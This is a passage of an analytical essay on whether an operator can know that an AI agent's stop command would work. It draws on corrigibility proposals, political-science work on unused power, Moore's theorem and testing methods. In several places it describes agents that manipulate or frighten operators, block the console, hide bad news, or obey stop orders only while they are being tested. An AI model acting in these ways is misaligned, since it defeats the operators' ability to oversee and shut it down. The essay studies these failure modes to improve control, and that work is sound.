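Models W and F both produce the best history over the 1,000 days, so this preference ranks them equally, even though it looks like a preference for a working stop order. It refers only to what happens. Let d(π) be the history that results from a policy π, and let v be any way of scoring histories. If no stop order comes, a policy of complying with stop orders and a policy of ignoring them have the same d(π), and so the same score v(d(π)). The operator's power consists in what would have happened if they had wanted a stop, so a goal concerned with this power has to compare what the policies would do in cases that don't occur.

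The ranking also gives the agent a reason to meddle with the operator. It does best if no order comes, so it gains by hiding bad news or blocking the console. If we rank a successful stop highest instead, the agent gains by frightening the operator into ordering one. Thornley proves a general result of this kind for an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or try to prevent or cause someone to press it. Under certain conditions on its preferences, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the button pressed.

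An agent could be rewarded only for matching the operator's orders, with 1 point if it stops when ordered or runs when not ordered, and 0 otherwise. If shutdown works only 95 percent of the time, a day with an order earns 0.95 points on average and a day without one earns 1, so the agent still gains by preventing orders. The operator also wants the order to *cause* the shutdown, but the reward requires only that the two coincide. An agent that stops because its job is done, at the same time that the operator habitually orders a stop, would earn every point.

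Someone who favours ranking histories can reply that a history includes not only the operator's log but also whether the agent disabled the switch, whether it deceived anyone, and what program it was running. If we rank every history with such faults low, we can separate a compliant agent from one that would have ignored an order to stop. This is a good reply, and it shows that the disagreement is partly about how much the word "history" covers. But whoever draws up the ranking must decide which programs count as faulty, and to do that they have to work out what each program would have done if ordered to stop, so the ranking still depends on a counterfactual.

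An agent that searches for the best history and tries to bring it about faces a further difficulty, because its own reasoning is part of that history. Suppose the highest-ranked history is one in which the agent only follows a short fixed rule. An agent that discovers this by comparing thousands of histories, and then imitates the rule, has already departed from that history by making the comparison.

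A goal can instead refer to the counterfactuals directly. In a proposal by Jessica Taylor that Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H=1)] + E[R_S | do(H=0)],

where R_N rewards its normal work and R_S rewards shutting down. Both requests are imposed, so the agent can't raise its score by making either one more likely. It also has a reason to keep shutdown possible, for example by not creating subagents that would carry on without it. An older method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for the reward it loses when a stop order comes. Even under favourable assumptions, Carey and Everitt show only that this method yields the weak version of instructability.

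Causal indifference doesn't guarantee human control. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the agent's best policy is to manipulate the user and then obey whatever request results. The agent has no reason to keep the user vigilant, and after the manipulation some users who would prefer a shutdown no longer ask for one. The average value to the user is −1/4, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

The definitions also differ in whether a record without any stop order can refute them:

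| Definition | What it requires | Can a record without a stop order refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable stop (AG EF stopped) | From every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to a stop. | No |
| Strategic ability (⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped) | The human has a strategy that leads to a stop whatever the others do. | No, if the strategy involves giving the order |
| Subjective ability | One strategy works from every state the human considers possible. | No, but a human who has only the record to go on lacks this ability, because they can't rule out Model F. |
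| Obedience | An imposed stop order always leads to shutdown. | No |
| Obedience on distribution | An order never occurs with the system still running. | No; the record satisfies it automatically. |
| Vigilance | The human orders a stop whenever their information favours one. | Yes, if their information on some day favoured a stop |
| Caution | A shutdown does the human no harm on average. | No, unless the system shut down for some other reason and the harm was visible |
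| Shutdown alignment | The system shuts down whenever the human's information favours it. | Yes, if it kept running on such a day |
| Non-obstruction, for all vigilance-preserving changes | After any such change, the human does at least as well as under a shutdown. | Only by revealing a lapse in vigilance |

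## Does a power that is never used show in the conduct of those subject to it?

The agent in the 1,000-day example works the same way whether or not the operator could stop it, so its work doesn't show whether the operator has that power. But people often behave differently because they know somebody has power over them. A department head who expects the director to veto a plan may drop it while it is still a draft. A list of the director's vetoes would be blank, but the abandoned draft is still some evidence of the director's power.

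Weaker people adjust their conduct, including how far they comply, to what they expect a stronger person to do, so a power could shape events for decades without anyone using it. Political scientists call this the rule, or law, of anticipated reactions. The idea comes from Carl Friedrich, who wrote about it in 1937 and again in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963).

### A threat that nobody has to make

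The rule causes trouble for anyone who wants to measure power by what its holder does. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), counts A as having power over B so far as A can get B to act in a way B otherwise would not. His measure of the amount is

M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act).

His example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

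Now suppose Jones already knows that this professor fails students who skip the book. He will read it with a probability of 0.99 whether or not he hears a threat, so M is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. The professor has power over Jones but doesn't need to threaten him, because Jones already expects to fail if he skips the book. Dahl also requires the professor's attempt to influence Jones to come before Jones's response, and here there is no attempt. We could rescue the measure by comparing professors who have the right to fail students with professors who don't, but a single record in which that right never changes doesn't allow the comparison.

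The political theorist Peter Morriss calls equating a power with its exercise the "exercise fallacy". A power is a capacity, and people have capacities they don't use. Steven Lukes, who had defined power as A affecting B, later conceded that he had made this mistake. Dowding discusses a second error that Morriss identifies, the "vehicle fallacy", which reduces power to the resources behind it. An operator who owns a console with a stop button has a resource but may not have the power to stop anything.

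Morriss is right about what power is, but Dahl's demand for observable decisions concerns how we could know that somebody has it, and there his argument is strong. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) considers the belief that a hidden group runs a town. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that covert leaders stand behind them. If those don't rule either, there may be others behind them, and so on, so no evidence could count against the belief. Dahl therefore complained, in a passage that Domhoff quotes, that two well-known writers on elites had not examined "an array of specific cases". Domhoff, a sociologist who also studies elites, is unimpressed and says that Dahl's probability equations never proved useful.

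A claim about an unused power can meet Dahl's objection as long as some observable conduct would count against the claim. Two researchers looked for such conduct in the relationship between the US Congress and its regulatory agencies.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s many observers thought that Congress had lost control of the agencies it had created. It seldom held oversight hearings, gave little attention to appointments and budgets, and often knew little about what the agencies did. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), point out that firm control would look the same. If an agency knows that Congress will punish it for straying, it doesn't stray, and Congress has no reason to hold hearings. The better this "club behind the door" works, the less often Congress has to use it.

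In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Moran therefore looked for evidence elsewhere, in the record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC was a hard case for them because by 1979 it had a reputation as the perfect example of a runaway agency.

Weingast and Moran measured what Congress wanted using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, gives each legislator. These scores alone correctly predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on Federal Trade Commission (FTC) matters. They calculated the average score of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC, along with its chairman's score. They measured what the agency did by the share of its cases brought under each of several laws. An agency following a more liberal subcommittee should bring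 more cases under new consumer laws, such as the Truth-in-Lending Act. It should bring fewer under older ones, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and the rules on labelling fur, wool and textiles.

Between 1964 and 1976, Truth-in-Lending cases made up a larger share of the caseload when the subcommittee's ADA scores were higher, and the two older kinds of case made up a smaller share. The chairman's score had a similar relationship with Truth-in-Lending cases.

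Weingast and Moran conclude that the supposedly "runaway" FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted all along, and that the overseers had changed. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979, its average ADA score fell from 57 to 26 and its chairman's from 50 to 32, while the Senate average fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress turned against the FTC, and over the next two years it halted a proposed rule on advertising to children, stopped the most controversial investigations and put new curbs on the agency's powers.

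This is good evidence against the view that the FTC ignored Congress, but weaker evidence that it acted because it feared punishment. Congress made its wishes known in these years. It passed new consumer laws, held hearings on subjects that the FTC then took up, and was still scolding the agency in 1977 for moving too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman from 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that oversaw it. An agency run by people who share the committee's opinions will do what the committee wants even if it has nothing to fear.

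The largest change in the subcommittee's preferences also came after the years the estimates cover. Weingast and Moran's results predict that a fall of 31 points would sharply reduce the share of Truth-in-Lending cases. But the FTC didn't adjust fast enough to avoid punishment. Weingast and Moran attribute this to the number of proceedings already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. Both explanations are plausible, but someone who believed in a runaway agency could have explained those two years in much the same way.

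The political scientist Terry Moe published the best-known critique in 1987. According to Wikisum's notes on Moe, which graduate students wrote, he attacked both the FTC evidence and the theory's logic. He argued that theorists of congressional control assume Congress is in control and then illustrate how its control might work, which shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. He also objected that they pay too much attention to Congress when other institutions influence agencies too.

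The last point matters most for reading the FTC's record. Presidents nominate the commissioners, and Moe had studied in 1982 how regulatory agencies' behaviour varied with the president in office. If a change in the public mood brings in a new president and new senators together, an agency that responds only to the president will still appear to follow the Senate. Other studies from the 1980s trace influence to presidents, through appointments and budgets, and to Congress, through the procedures it makes agencies follow. Bendor and Moe (1985) describe general agreement by then that agencies respond to politicians and interest groups, but dispute over how much discretion agencies keep and whose influence is greater. The finding that the FTC responded to somebody has therefore held up better than the claim that it responded to one subcommittee.

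### Conduct that moves with somebody else's preferences

Weingast and Moran's method applies well beyond Congress. We can check whether other people's conduct changes when the preferences of the person who holds a power change, instead of counting how often that person uses it.

Suppose we score an agency's policy from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more activism. The agency would choose 80 if left to itself. One version of the agency believes a committee will punish any policy more than 10 points from the committee's ideal. The other version expects no punishment, whatever it does.

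| Committee's ideal | Agency that expects punishment | Agency that expects none |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 | 40 | 80 |

If the second agency is right that the committee will never act, the committee punishes neither agency in any of these six cases, so counting punishments can't tell the two apart. Their policies differ only in the second and third rows. When the committee's ideal is 85, both agencies choose the policy they prefer and the committee is content. If the ideal stayed at 85 for thirty years, the record would contain no information about the agency's expectations. Even with the ideal fixed at 50, a steady policy of 60 could simply be what the agency prefers, so an observer has to see the ideal change to learn what the agency expects.

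Whatever changes the committee's preferences also must not affect the agency by another route. The 1976 turnover is an attractive case because the subcommittee changed far more than the Senate as a whole. The agency also has to be able to infer what the committee wants, or it can't adjust to it.

Finally, the influence might run the other way, from the agency to the committee. Dahl met this problem when ranking 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their votes. He describes a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. A chameleon who always guessed right would get the highest possible score for influence while influencing nobody. In the same way, a committee that came to favour whatever its agency was doing would look as if it were in charge. The order of events helps show who is influencing whom. Dahl gives the example of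 a company president whose every announcement turns out to have come first from the head of sales.

### A veto that need not work

Even if a study deals with all these problems, it establishes only that the agency *expects* punishment. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, two economists, have a concept that describes what happens if such an expectation is false. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a situation in which no player ever sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, although some of those beliefs may be wrong. It has two conditions:

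- Each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about how the others will act.
- Those beliefs are correct at every point that play actually reaches.

Nash equilibrium is stricter than self-confirming equilibrium because it also requires correct beliefs at the points that play never reaches. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) also treat chance as a player, so a person can be wrong about how the world would respond to an untried action.

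In the following game, a subordinate moves first and either complies with the superior's wishes or defies them. If the subordinate defies them, the superior issues a veto. As with the stop order, the veto would work in Model W and fail in Model F. The payoffs are invented:

| What happens | Subordinate gets | Superior gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate complies | 1 | 2 |
| Subordinate defies, veto works | −3 | 1 |
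| Subordinate defies, veto fails | 2 | 0 |

Let p be the subordinate's estimate of the probability that a veto would work. Defiance is then worth −3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 5p, on average. Compliance is worth 1, so the subordinate complies if p is more than 0.2.

Suppose the subordinate is 90 percent sure that the veto would work. Defiance then seems to be worth −2.5 points, so the subordinate complies this year and every year after. In Model W this is wise. In Model F the subordinate gets 1 point a year and never learns that defiance would have earned 2. Compliance in Model F is a self-confirming equilibrium, because the subordinate's false belief is about a veto that is never tried. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a subordinate with correct beliefs would defy the superior. The superior doesn't have to be bluffing, and may be just as sure that the veto works.

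The test of moving preferences gives the same result in both models. If the superior wants a new office in the north one year and in the south the next, a subordinate with this belief changes the plans to match, whether or not the veto would work.

Compliance doesn't even show that the subordinate is confident the veto would work. With these payoffs, a subordinate who thinks it has a one in four chance of working will comply. If a successful veto took away 18 points instead of 3, any chance above 5 percent would be enough to make the subordinate comply. The harsher the expected punishment, the less we can infer from compliance about how likely the subordinate thinks punishment is.

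### What keeps the belief accurate?

Whether compliance is evidence of the power itself depends on the likelihood ratio

P(compliance | veto would work) / P(compliance | veto would fail).

If people's beliefs about the veto have no connection with the truth, this ratio is 1 and their compliance is no evidence that the veto would work. In another invented example, if 90 percent of subordinates comply where the veto would work and 30 percent where it would fail, the ratio is 3. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how strongly people's beliefs are connected with the truth.

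A subordinate who wrongly thinks a superior's veto would fail defies the superior, suffers the veto and learns better. The opposite error, believing in a veto that would fail, leads to compliance, which gives the subordinate no new information. Fudenberg and Levine draw the same contrast for governments, which will see the results if a false belief leads them to adopt a bad policy but may never learn of their mistake if it leads them to reject a good one. We should therefore expect false belief in a power to be more common than false doubt about one among people who have complied for years.

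Some false beliefs last longer than others. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) compares two that might deter crime. If everyone believed that lightning strikes criminals dead, patient young people would risk a few crimes, survive, and stop believing it. The Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian law, relied instead on the belief that the river spares the innocent. An accused person had to leap into the river. If they drowned, the accuser took their house, and if they escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. Accusers who hold this belief will accuse only the guilty. An accuser could discover the error by accusing an innocent person, but accusers get a turn only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so the discovery would be of little use to them. In the model, patient people learn what follows from a single departure from their usual conduct, but errors about what follows from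 two or more departures can survive indefinitely.

By this reasoning, a patient subordinate who expects to play the game many times should not hold a false belief in the veto for long, since one act of defiance would expose it. An official who has two years left in office, or who would lose the job if overruled, has much less reason to try. Minor defiance may also mislead. A department head who overspends by 1 percent and hears nothing has learned only that the director ignores small sums, not whether the veto is real.

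People can also predict reactions they have never seen. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine study players who do this using what they know of their opponents' payoffs. In the veto game, the subordinate could predict in this way whether the superior would want to issue a veto, but not whether the veto would take effect, which depends on the world and not on the superior's wishes.

Even a holder's willingness to use a power is hard to judge. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, so the second person has a veto that certainly works. Proposers in laboratories offer close to half. Fudenberg and Levine found that proposers unknowingly lost money by making offers that earned them less on average than a different offer would have. These losses were three to five times as large as those responders knowingly took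 by rejecting offers. Most subjects play only about ten rounds, too few to learn what share of people would reject each offer.

The FTC learned what Congress could do in 1979, when Congress began to curb the agency. If Congress had the same powers a decade earlier, any fear the FTC had of them then was justified. But one of the curbs, the legislative veto, was later ruled unconstitutional. It allowed Congress to cancel an agency's rule without passing a new law, and Weingast and Moran counted 193 statutes that already contained one. The Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in 1983, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, but only after someone had provoked a veto and challenged it in court. Any agency that had quietly trimmed its rules to avoid a veto had been deferring to a power that would not have survived such a challenge.

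## How much can trials of the command settle?

Federal agencies learned that the legislative veto was invalid only after somebody had provoked one and challenged it. The operator in the running example can run a trial, which is a deliberate use of the stop command to see its effect, on a quiet green day without waiting for trouble. If Model W and Model F are the only candidates, one trial is enough to decide between them.

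A longer list of candidate models requires more trials. A model in which the order works six times in ten will probably pass the first trial, but it has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 successes all but rule it out. A model in which the order works 99 times in 100 has an 82 percent chance of passing all 20. It takes 299 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent.

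These figures assume that every trial has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the earlier ones. An agent that changes each time somebody stops it breaks this assumption.

### A machine that obeys until the tests end

In 1956 Edward Moore asked what experiments can reveal about a machine whose workings are unknown. His machines have a finite number of states, and each input moves the machine to a definite next state. The experimenter sees only the outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes Moore's result that after any experiment on any machine, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

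We can prove this by building such a machine. Suppose the original machine, M, has n states, and the longest run in the experiment has k inputs. The rival, M′, is a copy of M with a counter:

1. Each state of M′ is a pair (s, i), where s is a state of M and i is the number of inputs so far. The counter stops at k + 1.
2. Each input changes s exactly as it would in M.
3. While i is at most k, M′ gives the same output as M. Once i reaches k + 1, it gives a different one.

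M′ matches M throughout the experiment, but a single extra input reveals the difference. M′ needs at most n(k + 2) states. Testing several copies of the machine at once doesn't help, because each copy has its own counter.

Applied to the agent, this gives a model that obeys the first 20 stop orders and ignores the rest. After 20 successful trials, it fits the results as well as Model W does. A 21st success would refute it, but not a model that obeys the first 21 orders and then ignores the rest. Enough trials can refute any one of these rivals, but no number of trials can refute them all. The problem with the quiet record is different, because no number of further green days would distinguish W from F.

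Nobody would build a counter of this kind into a stop command on purpose, but an ordinary fault could have the same effect. Suppose the agent has to save a large file each time before it can shut down. If the disk has room for 20 files, the agent will obey the first 20 orders and fail to shut down on the 21st. Engineers can check the disk, but only if it occurs to them that disk space might matter.

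Fields points out that experiments can therefore put a lower limit on the number of states a system has, but never an upper one. Scientists may still assume that a system has only the states they have found and design further tests on that basis, but they can't claim that the tests have proved the assumption.

Fields also argues that no finite series of readings can prove that they all came from the same system. In his example, an observer has only a Geiger counter, which shows 3 counts per second when it is one metre from a cobalt source. It shows the same count two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. If somebody removed the cobalt and put the caesium two metres away, the observer would not notice. Similarly, if an operator's console only displays "stopped", somebody could replace the agent with a new version between the tenth and eleventh trials, and the display would look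 the same.

### When the number of states has a limit

Moore's rival needs extra states for its counter, so a known limit on the number of states changes the result. If two machines with n and m states differ at all, some sequence of fewer than n + m inputs will reveal the difference. To show this, we pool the states of both machines and group together those that no sequence of length j can tell apart. Each time j increases by one, either a group splits or the grouping never changes again. With n + m states, at most n + m − 1 splits are possible.

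A tester who knows both numbers could therefore try every sequence of that length and be certain of the answer. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described much smaller sets of tests that are still sufficient. Suppose the specification has n states and the tester is sure that the real system has at most m. Each test in Chow's method has three parts:

1. a sequence of inputs that reaches a state in the specification, followed in some tests by one further input, so that the tests cover every state and every move
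2. any sequence of up to m − n inputs, to expose extra states
3. a sequence that distinguishes the state the system should now be in from the others

If the system passes every test, it behaves exactly as specified. This conclusion requires a reset that reliably returns the system to its starting state before each test. Restarting the agent doesn't do this if its files stay on the disk.

The second part makes the method require many trials. If there are ten possible inputs, each extra state the system might have multiplies the number of these sequences by ten. A combination lock shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the console has ten ordinary commands besides the stop order, and the agent obeys every stop order except one that comes immediately after a certain sequence of six ordinary commands. A wrong command sends the lock back to its start, and so does any ordinary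 command after the sequence is complete. The lock needs only six extra states, five for a partly entered sequence and one for the complete sequence.

Each stop order tests only the six commands just before it, so the testers may need a million stop orders to find the bad sequence. At one a minute, that would take nearly two years. A twelve-command code would add only six states to the lock, but the search would take about 1.9 million years.

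An upper limit on the number of states a computer can be in is easy to find, but it may be too large to be useful for testing. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states, a number with 2,467 digits. Testers need a much smaller limit, and they can only get one by knowing how the system was built.

### Choosing which orders to try

Testers with a definite list of candidates can concentrate on the trials that separate them. Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure they call Interventional Separation Selection. Each intervention has a cost, which increases with how far it departs from the observed situation, and the tester sets a limit on the cost of any one intervention. The procedure then has four steps:

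1. List every model that fits the record.
2. Find an allowed intervention on which at least two of these models disagree. The usual choice is the cheapest.
3. Carry it out and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no allowed intervention separates any of the remaining models.

Suppose it is a day when the network is quiet and the agent is in the middle of a job. Besides W and F, the operator considers a "network" model, in which the order fails only on an overloaded network, and a "job" model, in which it works only between jobs. The operator can give the order as things are, or first overload the network, let the job finish, or both. Each change costs 1, including the order itself. The models predict the following results:

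| Trial | Cost | W | F | Network model | Job model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 1 | stops | runs on | stops | runs on |
| Order on an overloaded network | 2 | stops | runs on | runs on | runs on |
| Order between jobs | 2 | stops | runs on | stops | stops |
| Order between jobs on an overloaded network | 3 | stops | runs on | runs on | stops |

The operator starts with the easiest trial, the order on its own. If the agent stops, this refutes F and the job model. W and the network model still predict different results on an overloaded network, so the operator overloads it and orders another stop. If the agent stops again, only W is left. No method could guarantee to single out one of the four models in fewer than two trials, because one trial with two possible results can only divide them into two groups.

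If the operator had allowed only trials that cost 1, the procedure would have ended after the first order, with both W and the network model still possible. The operator would not know which was right, but would know that an order works on a quiet network, because both models predict it. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this result a certificate. Whatever the cost limit, the certificate guarantees that every remaining model gives the right answer for every allowed intervention, including those nobody has carried out.

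The true model always predicts the right result, so the procedure never discards it. Each intervention removes at least one model from a finite list, so eventually all the remaining models make the same predictions about every allowed intervention. Those predictions must be correct, because the true model is one of the remaining models. The operator can check that the remaining models agree without knowing which one is true.

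The number of trials needed depends mostly on how much the operator assumes at the start. An operator who allowed any combination of answers to the four trials would have 16 models and might need all four. With ten yes-or-no conditions instead of two, there would be 1,024 combinations of circumstances, and each would need its own trial without further assumptions.

### Networks that read colour

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks that classify pictures of three handwritten digits. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. The first digit points to the left of the other two if it is small and to the right if it is large. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is large. In the observed pictures, large digits are coloured close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right by reading either shape or colour.

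Ordinary classifiers trained on these pictures learned to rely on colour, so they made no errors on new pictures but broke the shape rule on 26 percent of small edits. The figure fell to 3 percent when the researchers gave one training digit in ten a random colour, because those digits provided evidence that the other pictures lacked.

The researchers then audited 18 networks on ten pictures each. An auditor could recolour a digit, at a cost equal to the change in colour on a scale from 0 (green) to 1 (red), or swap it for one of the other size, at a cost of 1. With a limit of 0.5 per intervention, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to certify a network's output to within 0.05. This average excludes three networks that the researchers built to violate the auditor's assumptions. The interventions for each picture cost 4.0 in total, compared with 33.9 for random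 interventions under the same stopping rule.

Every certificate was correct when the auditor's list included the true model, which it did for 96 percent of pictures. The researchers checked this by carrying out every allowed intervention in all 1,728 runs. For the remaining pictures, 12 percent of certificates were wrong.

The three special networks show how a certificate can be false without any warning. In every model on the list, a network selects a digit using one particular internal reading of the pointer. These three networks used a separate reading instead, so changing the first one had no effect on the selection. When auditors could change the first reading directly and the cost limit was 1, 97 percent of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure saves trials by testing only interventions for which the models predict different results, so it can miss an error that all the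 models share, as it did here.

Khanzadeh and colleagues' remedy is to try some random interventions afterwards, including ones on which the models agree. Twenty of these exposed 69 percent of the false certificates. By their formula, if the remaining models are wrong about 5 percent of interventions, about 60 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding an error. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the true model is on the list, and they would almost certainly miss a rare fault like the combination lock.

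The operator's four models could also share a mistake, since they all assume that the agent's response depends only on the network and the job. If the agent obeys only the first two orders, the two trials will rule out every model except Model W, but the third order will fail. The audited networks were unusually easy to inspect because each had a single internal unit for its reading of each digit. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that in networks without such units, an auditor would first have to learn where the readings are.

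### Copies of a system in mid-run

All these trials test what a system does after certain inputs. Some differences that matter for control between processes depend on which options are still open at a particular moment. To find those differences, a tester may have to try several inputs from exactly the same state.

The late-deciding agent's review settles whether it will stop or work, while the early-deciding agent's launch has already settled this. If each outcome has a probability of one half, a tester who starts either agent 100 times will see it stop in about 50 runs and work in the others. Restarting from the beginning can't distinguish the two agents, because each launch gives the early-deciding agent a new chance to go either way.

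The tester can see the difference by copying the agent just after launch and sending both copies through the review. The early-deciding agent's copies always do the same thing, while the late-deciding agent's copies do different things half the time. If the tester repeats this for ten launches, the chance that the late-deciding agent's copies never differ is 1 in 1,024.

Samson Abramsky's tests for bisimulation, and those of Kim Larsen and Arne Skou, rely on copying the system. In the matching game, the attacker can choose a new move from whatever state the last round reached, so a tester who wants to check every choice needs a fresh copy wherever the choices branch, and sometimes copies of those copies. The tester must also see every move the system could make from each state. Abramsky's tests assume the tester can do this, while Larsen and Skou rely on repetition. If every possible move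 has at least a one in ten chance of occurring on each trial, testing 44 copies leaves less than a 1 percent chance of missing any particular move.

For software, this is often practical. An engineer can save the memory and files of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) mid-job, start a copy, and order the copy to stop while the original carries on working. The operator can then test the order in many of the agent's actual working states. An engineer who kept a snapshot from last Tuesday can even give Tuesday's agent the order it never received. Copies also make long tests safer, since the engineer can fill a copied disk without filling the real one, but they don't refute Moore's theorem.

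A snapshot contains only what the engineer can save. It doesn't include a program that the agent has started on another company's server, or the recipient of an email it sent an hour ago. A copy restored from the snapshot has to run either in a simulation, which may differ from the real world, or in the real world, where its actions have real effects. We can't copy people. If an operator hesitates at a red light, we can't return them to the same state of mind and see whether they act the second time. We can run another exercise, but the operator will remember the first.

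### Running a language model again

Language models are an especially favourable case. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each at random with probabilities that depend on all the text so far. The text is its only memory of earlier steps, so anyone who has saved the text can restart the model from any point in it.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that this also answers questions about the past. Suppose a model received one prompt on Tuesday and we want to know how it might have replied to another. On his account, we can give it the other prompt today, because the probabilities of its replies are the same as they would have been on Tuesday, provided the model and its settings haven't changed.

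Beckers treats the choice of each token as truly random, with no hidden cause that determines it. Each token also depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt puts every later choice in a situation that didn't occur on Tuesday. Tuesday's reply therefore gives us no information about what would have followed a different prompt, and no reason to adjust the probabilities for that prompt. Beckers concludes that seeing, doing and imagining, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, give the same probabilities as long as we change only the prompt.

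This result doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which covers only structural causal models. In those, hidden noise determines every outcome, whereas in Beckers's models chance is part of the mechanism. Even so, if nobody has ever included a stop order in a prompt, somebody still has to run the model with one or calculate the probabilities from its code.

One can object that a computer doesn't really choose at random. It uses a formula that turns a starting number, such as the time on its clock, into numbers that look random. If we knew that number for Tuesday, we could work out exactly what the model would have written. Beckers replies that this answer would depend on irrelevant details, since the most likely reply to the other prompt could be different if we also supposed that it was Wednesday. He regards real chance as the intended interpretation of a language model, which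 seems reasonable for questions about how such a model tends to respond. But somebody who had saved the starting number could find out more than the probabilities about one particular run.

Beckers also notes that the result fails for Markov decision processes, in which each state depends only on the one before. Suppose an agent of this kind crashed at two o'clock, and its state at one o'clock gave it a one in ten chance of crashing. The operator could have paused it at noon, and it would still have reached the same state by one o'clock. Under Beckers's rule, the same situation keeps its actual outcome, so the agent would still have crashed. A new run with a pause would crash only one time in ten. Many complete agents also work with files, networks and other programs, so even if the result holds for their language model, it may not hold for the whole system.

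### Harm on half of all days

Even unlimited trials can leave open whether a stop would have averted a particular harm. Suppose the agent supplies a clinic with power through line A, and a switch connects the clinic to line B when the agent shuts down. Many trials have shown that a stop order always shuts the agent down, and that the clinic loses power on half of the days with a stop order and half of the days without one. On Tuesday the operator gave no order, and the clinic lost power. The trials don't establish whether a stop would have prevented that outage.

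Here are two models that fit all the trials:

- **Shared fault.** Each day, with equal probability, either both lines work or both are down.
- **Separate faults.** Each day exactly one line is down, and it is equally likely to be either.

| Line A that day | Harm without a stop? | Harm with a stop, if faults are shared? | Harm with a stop, if faults are separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | yes | yes | no |
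| Working | no | no | yes |

If the faults are shared, an order to stop would not have averted any of the harms that occurred on days without one. If the faults are separate, the order would have averted all of those harms but caused harm on all the other days without one. In both models, the probability of harm is one half whether or not the operator gives the order. No trial of the order can tell the two models apart, because the operator can't both give and withhold it on the same day.

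Emadi proves this for models with the same structure. Two such models give the same probabilities under every intervention that sets any of the observed variables to fixed values, even when every combination of those values occurs with positive probability. Ten independent clinics, each with either shared or separate faults, give 2^10 = 1,024 models. If an experiment can have at most R different results across the models, t experiments can distinguish at most R^t models. Here a result is the full set of probabilities, which is the same in every model, so R is 1 and no number of these experiments can distinguish the models.

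The uncertainty is smaller when a stop makes a large difference on average. Suppose harm occurs on 50 days in 100 without a stop and on 10 days in 100 with one. At most 10 of the 50 harms could have happened despite a stop, so a stop would have averted at least 40 of them, or 80 percent. If trials show that harm never occurs after a stop, a stop would have averted all 50.

Other evidence can also settle what a stop on Tuesday would have done. An engineer who inspected line B that day and found it working would know that a stop would have kept the power on. In a simulation, one could save the random numbers for a day and run that day twice, once with the order and once without. The inspection reveals the hidden state of the lines and the rerun holds it fixed, while trials on different days can do neither. If there were no hidden state, and real chance settled whether line B would fail only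 at the moment the clinic switched to it, neither model would be right. A stop on Tuesday would then have had a one in two chance of keeping the power on.

An operator deciding whether to order a stop tomorrow doesn't need to know which model is true, since harm is equally likely under both. But the difference matters if the operator can check line A first, because when line A is down, a stop prevents the harm if the faults are separate and does nothing if they are shared. An inquiry into Tuesday's power cut also needs to know which model is true to decide whether the operator could have prevented it.

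## Does a successful drill show that a real command would work?

A drill is a trial planned as a rehearsal. An operator who drills the stop order usually wants to learn the probability that the order will fail when they need it. Suppose every drill so far has succeeded.

If the order fails with probability p, then n independent drills all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

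upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure probability p were above its 95% upper limit, the chance of n successful drills in a row would be less than 1 in 20. For more than about 30 drills, the limit is close to 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this shortcut in 1983 as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use this rule instead of assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

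| Drills, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Jose (2023) gives the formula quality engineers use to plan tests, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where n is the number of tests, C is the confidence they want and R is the reliability. The formula applies only if no test fails. If one drill fails, the operator needs 93 drills in total, instead of 59, to support a limit of 5 percent. Normally somebody repairs the fault, and the count has to start again because the earlier drills tested a different system.

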